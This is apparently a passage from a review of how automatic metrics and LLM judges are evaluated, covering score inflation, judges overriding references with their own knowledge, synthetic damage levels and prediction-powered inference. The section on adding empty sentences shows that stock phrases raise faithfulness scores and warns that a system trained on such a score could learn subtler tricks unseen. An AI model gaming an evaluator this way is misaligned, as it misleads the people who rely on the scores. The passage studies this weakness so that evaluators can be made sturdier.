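A steady score tells us less about an evaluator when it starts near zero. MiniCheck's average score for the experts' original summaries of stories was only 0.11 to 0.19 out of 1, depending on how much surrounding text it was given, so its scores had little room to fall. BARTScore was similarly steady on stories and papers, where its averages were about 0.03, but fell on court judgments, where they were about 0.15. A program checked that the edits had kept the meaning, without human review.

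### Adding empty sentences

If evaluators reward surface features, a developer could raise a system's scores without improving its summaries. To find wording that might do this, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries, and settled on "the document discusses". They also tried adding a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. The table shows some of their most striking examples, which use the assertion for the first three evaluators and "The document discusses" for MiniCheck.

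| Evaluator | Summary alone | Added words alone | Both together | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average, which suggests that the problem is the near-perfect score for words that report nothing from the source. For SummaC and AlignScore, the gain is larger than averaging would give.

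Across the whole test, adding either phrase raised these four evaluators' scores by about 0.1 to 0.15. That was often more than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. A human reader would spot these phrases immediately, but a system trained to maximise an evaluator's score could learn subtler ones without anyone noticing.

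### Sources that contradict common knowledge

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it true claims from Wikipedia and false versions made by substitution, along with documents that supported one or the other. As a judge, it should score a claim by whether the document supports it, even if the document is wrong.

When the document was true, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the document was false, so that the unsupported claim was the true one, this rose to 3.1%, a small but real increase. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims also narrowed significantly. Some of the 3.1% may come from altered documents that didn't fully support the false claim.

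Other judges did much worse on a related task. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers to questions against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. For each question, the models graded one answer that matched the reference they were given and one that did not, so a model that rejected everything would score 50%. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The typical mistake was to reject answers that matched the replacement.

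A random replacement can be absurd, so a judge might reasonably treat it as a mistake in the reference. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the science questions when the replacements were plausible. When the replacement matched a judge's own belief, that judge's loss nearly disappeared, which is strong evidence that the judges' own knowledge caused the errors.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Model size didn't consistently help, but reasoning seemed to. With random replacements on the science questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points and its reasoning version lost 14. Prompting was less reliable. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the same questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.

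*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when grading answers. The paper suggests that stronger models might do this even more, but its evidence is GPT-5.2's results on other tasks.

Newer judges can still treat true and false inputs differently. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models write texts from true, altered and invented facts about Czechia and Slovakia. The researchers rated 648 of the texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input and compared their ratings with those of language-model judges. One judge, Kimi K3, gave higher scores than the researchers did, by an average of 0.35 points for true inputs but only 0.16 for altered ones.

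This bias of 0.19 points matters because the researchers wanted to know whether the nine models made more mistakes with altered facts. On the full set of matched texts, Kimi scored those with altered facts 0.05 points lower, a difference smaller than its own bias. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored them 0.18 points lower, which would have looked like a clear finding about the models. Its overall agreement with people did not reveal this, as 81% of its scores were within a point of the human scores on the texts used to tune the prompt.

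It isn't clear that the judges' knowledge caused this bias. Kimi wrongly classified 44% of the texts based on true facts as altered, and neither judge was harsher than people on texts it took to be altered. The human-rated sample also deliberately included many poor texts, so the size of the bias may differ in ordinary output.

### Damaged texts instead of human ratings

Since edits reveal faults that human ratings can miss, they might also replace the ratings. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this as follows:

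1. A language model rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage. For answers to questions, level 0 is a paraphrase, level 2 leaves out a detail, level 3 gets one detail wrong, and level 5 is a confident falsehood.
2. Each evaluator scores the damaged texts, and the researchers calculate how well its scores follow the damage levels.
3. They rank the evaluators by this correlation and compare the ranking with the one from human ratings. The Spearman correlation between the two is the "meta-correlation".

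The study tested seven evaluators, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, each in four versions. Three open models produced the damaged texts using two kinds of prompt.

The method worked best for answering questions. The meta-correlation was 0.78 to 0.96 on Czech questions and 0.21 to 0.87 on English reading comprehension. For news summaries, it was 0.83 with one set of texts from Qwen 3 but 0.04 with one from Llama 3.3. For English-to-Czech translation, it was 0.28 to 0.49. It reached 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, but Eigler and colleagues point out that ROUGE's standard version discards most Cyrillic letters. ROUGE's scores were therefore useless by either measure, which made the evaluators easier to rank.

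A low meta-correlation doesn't always lead to a bad choice of evaluator. On English-to-Czech translation, one set of damaged texts from Llama 4 Scout had a meta-correlation of only 0.28, yet it gave the same top four evaluators as the human ratings. The rankings differed on the other 24, most of which had nearly equal correlations with human ratings.

The disagreement was more serious on news summaries, where one version of BLEURT ranked first on both Llama models' texts but 15th of 28 by human ratings. One likely reason is that the human scores counted how many of the reference's facts a summary covered, while the more severe edits made statements false.

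The correlations can differ even when the rankings match closely. In the Czech test with a meta-correlation of 0.96, BLEU's correlations were 0.03 to 0.13 with the damage levels and 0.34 to 0.48 with human ratings. The method also assumes that readers would agree with the order of the levels, for example that a missing detail is better than a wrong one.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Gabriel and colleagues had already found that an evaluator can be sensitive to artificial errors but not to real ones. They inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries, using error types found in the output of summarisation systems. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the average score from the question-based detector FEQA fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three errors involving names or other entities, and the score's correlation with the number of errors was −1.00. On 250 model-written summaries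 in which people had marked the errors, the correlation was 0.04.

Averaging explains much of this contrast. The −1.00 comes from three points, each an average over hundreds of summaries, while the 0.04 comes from single summaries. BERTScore also reached −1.00 on the artificial errors, though its average fell only from 83.5 to 83.2 between one error and three. But averaging doesn't explain why BERTScore, with a correlation of −0.17, did better than FEQA on the real errors. On summaries of chat conversations, neither had a significant correlation with real errors. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that the most rigorous test still needs texts labelled by people.

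Artificial errors may be easier to detect than the errors systems make, which are often fluent and plausible. Swapping a name or number can make a sentence odd in itself, so an evaluator could give it a low score without comparing it to the source.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined what affects the ratings of two small judge models. They gave each model a damaged summary, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the undamaged version, and measured how far the rating recovered. For wrong names and numbers, the recovery came mostly from replacing activity at the altered word, which suggests that the models had detected the error itself. However, they kept only pairs of summaries in which the damage had changed the rating, so the results don't show how often the models miss an error.

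Controlled edits also can't show how often each kind of error occurs in practice. An evaluator that catches wrong names but misses wrong dates would suit only a system that rarely gets dates wrong. Somebody has to read a system's texts to find out which errors it makes. Eigler and colleagues also accept that a new task or language may need a small set of human ratings to check their method.

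## Counting the human ratings an evaluator saves

If people have to rate some texts anyway, an evaluator can still reduce the number they need to rate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried this with news summaries and answers to questions, and the savings were small.

### Savings of 7% to 13%

Chaganty and colleagues wanted to estimate the average human rating of one system's texts. Researchers usually have people rate a random sample, but the sample may contain unusually good texts. An automatic evaluator can score all the system's texts at almost no cost. If the rated texts have higher automatic scores than the rest, the sample is probably better than average, and the researcher can lower the estimate accordingly. Statisticians call this technique control variates.

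The share of ratings it saves follows from the formula that Chaganty and colleagues derived:

share saved = ρ² / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the average ratings that an unlimited number of people would give. The noise ratio γ is the variance among people's ratings of the same text, divided by the variance in quality between texts.

Crowdworkers provided about 10,000 judgments for measuring the savings in human ratings. Some rated summaries from four systems on a three-point scale, and others judged whether four systems had answered questions correctly. The automatic scores came from BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity. The savings ranged from 7% to 13%, depending on the task, the system and the question the workers were asked.

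For one question-answering system, ROUGE-L correlated only weakly with correctness (0.31). Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5.

The other reason was noise in the human ratings. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so half the variance in single ratings came from the raters. Even a perfect evaluator would save only half the ratings, because averaging out the raters' errors would still take the other half. In general, the largest possible saving is 1/(1 + γ), which is the reliability of a single rating. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a larger saving from the same evaluator, so any improvement has to come from better evaluators or less noisy ratings.

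They reduced the noise by having workers correct each summary and measuring how much of it they changed. This lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36, but a corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rated one. By their formula, a study using corrections would need about a third fewer summaries for the same relative precision but would cost about 80% more. An evaluator can therefore save a larger share of the ratings even as the study becomes more expensive.

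### Comparing two systems

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned the same idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a program. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapted it to comparing two systems. Suppose systems A and B each summarise the same 1,000 articles.

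1. The evaluator scores all 2,000 summaries. For each article, the researcher subtracts B's score from A's.
2. People rate both summaries of 100 randomly chosen articles, and the researcher again subtracts B's rating from A's.
3. The researcher averages the evaluator's differences over the 900 unrated articles. This is a first estimate of A's lead, but it may be biased.
4. On the 100 rated articles, the researcher subtracts the evaluator's average difference from the human one. The result is the correction.
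5. Adding the correction to the first estimate gives the final one.

For example, the evaluator might put A ahead by 0.50 points on the unrated articles and 0.60 on the rated ones, where human raters put A ahead by only 0.20. The correction is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40, and the final estimate is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. This is lower than the human figure of 0.20 because, judging by the evaluator's scores, A's lead is slightly larger on the rated articles than on the others.

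If the evaluator favoured A by a further 0.30 points on every article, its two averages would be 0.80 and 0.90. The estimate would still be 0.80 + (0.20 − 0.90) = 0.10.

The bias doesn't have to be the same on every article. Let D be the average human difference, Fᵣ the evaluator's average difference on the rated articles and Fᵤ its average on the unrated ones. With a weight λ on the evaluator's scores,

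estimate = λFᵤ + (D − λFᵣ)

Because the rated articles are a random sample, Fᵣ and Fᵤ have the same expected value, however biased the evaluator is. The two terms with λ therefore cancel on average, leaving the expected human difference. This holds for any fixed λ, so the evaluator and the human raters can use different scales.

*PPI++* (2023) added a way to choose the weight λ from the data. A useless evaluator gets a weight near 0, so the estimate is roughly the ordinary average of the human ratings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method remains valid when predictions are poor, but the estimate becomes no more precise.

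### The saving ratio

Suppose there are so many unrated articles that chance hardly affects Fᵤ. Write d and f for the human and automatic differences on one article, and L for the number of rated articles. The variance of the estimate is then

[ Var(d) − 2λ Cov(d, f) + λ² Var(f) ] / L

This is smallest when λ = Cov(d, f) / Var(f). Substituting that value gives

Var(d) × (1 − r²) / L

where r is Pearson's correlation between d and f. Human ratings alone would give a variance of Var(d)/L, so they would have to cover L/(1 − r²) articles to be as precise. The share of ratings saved is therefore r².

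Gao and colleagues calculate r² for every pair of systems and call the average the prediction-powered saving ratio. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, so a study that needed 1,000 rated articles would need 910. A 40% saving requires a correlation of about 0.63.

When the goal is to estimate a single system's average rating, r is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings across that system's texts. The highest positive correlation in the restaurant and hotel study was 0.33, which would save 11% of the human ratings if it were a Pearson coefficient.

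Because r is squared, an evaluator whose differences had a correlation of −0.63 with the human differences would also save 40%, though the method would give it a negative weight. Pearson's formula subtracts each list's average, so a constant bias towards one system doesn't reduce an evaluator's saving. The saving ratio therefore doesn't depend on the average differences between systems, which are all that a system-level correlation uses.

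Counting the ratings saved can rank evaluators very differently from correlation. On English-to-Chinese translations from WMT 2023, the evaluator prismSrc had a system-level Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with human scores, while XCOMET-XL reached 0.89. But prismSrc would save 7.4% of the human ratings and XCOMET-XL 4.4%. Someone who could collect no human ratings would still be better off with XCOMET-XL's ranking of the systems.

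The sentinels that use only the original sentence would save no human ratings in a comparison of two systems, because they give both translations the same score. They could still help estimate one system's average with fewer ratings, by showing whether the rated sentences were harder than the rest.

### Six translation collections

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT translations, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 evaluators. People had rated all the translations, so the researchers could hide most of the ratings and check the estimates against the full set. In each trial, they kept the ratings for 20 to 200 inputs and used only automatic scores for another 800.

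The 95% confidence intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. These intervals were narrow but often in the wrong place. Adding the correction raised the figure to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The table shows the savings for the best evaluator on each set and for BLEU.

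| Translations | Best evaluator | Saved by best | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | Metric-X | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | Metric-X | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | Metric-X | 12.4% | 4.3% |

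Even the best savings in human ratings are modest, and the design of the human study can matter more. When people rated the two systems on different inputs instead of the same ones, the variance of the human estimate rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the collection.

The researchers also counted how many ratings each evaluator saved when the goal was an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two systems. Across evaluators, these counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the saving ratio, so the ratio identifies the most useful evaluators. However, the check left out pairs of systems that human ratings alone could not distinguish reliably. Savings matter most for those pairs, but even with an evaluator they may remain too hard to distinguish. For example, detecting a difference of 0.1 points on SummEval would take 1,100 rated articles, and a saving of 15%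 would still leave 935 to rate.

The saving ratio distinguished more pairs of evaluators than the usual system-level measures did. On the English-to-German data, it found significant differences in 412 of 465 pairs, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy. It also gave more stable rankings. But Gao and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for measures of agreement, since it measures something different.

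All six collections contain translations, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. For summarisation, Chaganty and colleagues' figures date from 2018, before language-model judges, and concern one system's average rating. Neither study covers data-to-text. Researchers can't calculate the saving ratio from the correlations in other studies, because most of these pool texts from different systems or compare system averages. They would have to correlate the differences between two systems' texts for the same inputs, and SummEval and WebNLG contain the ratings needed to do this.

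### Conditions for the saving

The method needs many more unrated inputs than rated ones to reach its full saving. With U unrated inputs and L rated ones, it saves a fraction r² × U/(L + U) of the human ratings, where r is the evaluator's correlation with them. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.63 saves 40% when unrated inputs are plentiful, but only 20% when there are as many rated inputs as unrated ones. Unrated inputs are easy to find for CNN and Daily Mail summaries, since people rate only a small part of the test set.

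The rated texts must also come from the same population as the unrated ones. If people rate only short articles, and the evaluator favours system A mainly on long ones, the correction will be too small. Selecting the rated texts at random prevents this. Some human checks in earlier studies would need adjustment because researchers deliberately picked inputs with many errors.

The evaluator also should not have learned from the ratings used to compute the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of those data. Suppose a researcher tries 50 prompts for a language-model judge and keeps the one whose scores best match the human ratings of the 100 articles. The judge will probably seem more accurate on those articles than it is on the rest, so the correction will miss some of the judge's bias. Tuning the prompt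 on a separate set of ratings avoids the problem.

The method is also less reliable in small samples. In simulations with 20 rated inputs and no difference between the systems, its standard significance test found a difference in up to 12.3% of trials instead of the intended 5%. The test has to estimate several variances and a correlation from very few ratings. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. The saving ratio is also too high in small samples, because a squared correlation can't be negative. Even a useless evaluator will seem to save about 1% with 100 rated inputs and 5% with 20.

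Finally, the method treats the human ratings as correct. An "unbiased" estimate matches, on average, the result these raters would give if they read every text. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers responded to different things, so the method would estimate a different quantity for each panel, and neither correction would show which panel had measured the intended quality.

### Predicting the ratings themselves

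*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) also replaces correlation with a measure of usefulness, but its measure is how well an evaluator's scores can predict human ratings of single texts. It focuses on subjective qualities, such as whether a text matches somebody's writing style.

In the task, language models rewrote one text in the style of another. The collection has 10,038 examples, each with two rewrites, in ten languages including Bengali, Frisian and Swahili. Three people rated every rewrite for style, factual accuracy, usability and "leakage", meaning content wrongly carried over from the text that supplied the style. The 32 evaluators ranged from edit distance to language-model judges such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

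For each language and quality, Jangra and de Wynter converted an evaluator's scores to the human scale and trained a regression model to predict the average human rating from them. They then measured the average size of the model's errors, E, on texts it had not seen:

quality score = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − Eₕ)

E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and Eₕ is one person's error in predicting the other two people's ratings. If the constant guess is off by 1.0 point on average, a person by 0.4 and the evaluator's predictions by 0.7, the evaluator scores 0.5.

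The table compares these scores with ordinary correlations, averaged over the ten languages. LaBSE is a neural model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Evaluator | Spearman with style ratings | Quality score, style | Quality score, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Edit distance | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
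| All evaluators combined | – | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Gemma's scores correlate far better than LaBSE's with human ratings of style, but LaBSE does better after calibration. This is partly because LaBSE's scores rose with the style ratings in most languages but fell sharply with them in Frisian and Japanese, so its correlations largely cancelled out in the average. The regression fits the direction of the relationship separately for each language, so, as with the saving ratio, an evaluator can do well even if its scores fall as the human ratings rise.

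LaBSE would still need human ratings to judge style in a new language, because without them nobody would know whether a high score was good or bad. Every evaluator in the comparison was also trained on about 160 rated rewrites per language, which a researcher with a new task may not have.

Combining evaluators helped most with style, where the score was 0.78, up from 0.43 for the best single evaluator available in all ten languages. For leakage, one evaluator already captured most of the information in the ratings. The combined figures may be slightly too high, since Jangra and de Wynter chose the type of regression model by its results on the same test data.

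Their own results cast doubt on their claim that the quality score is comparable across languages. An evaluator can look better in one language than another just because the raters in that language were less consistent. On style and usability, evaluators scored lower in languages where the raters agreed more closely, because close agreement makes Eₕ small and the human standard harder to reach. For usability in Japanese, some scores exceeded 1 because one rater often disagreed with the other two.

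The lower end of the scale has a weakness too. Suppose people give 90% of texts a 0 and the rest a 4. Always guessing the average, 0.4, produces an average error of 0.72, while always guessing 0 produces an average error of 0.40. A model could therefore earn a positive score just by moving its predictions towards the most common rating. The data had similarly lopsided ratings in Bengali, Korean, French and English, where between 84% and 94% of the rewrites had the best rating for factual accuracy or leakage.

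Researchers could also combine evaluators to produce the automatic scores for prediction-powered inference. The combination would save more ratings if its score differences correlated more strongly with human score differences, as long as it was trained on different texts from those used for the correction. Neither study tested this.
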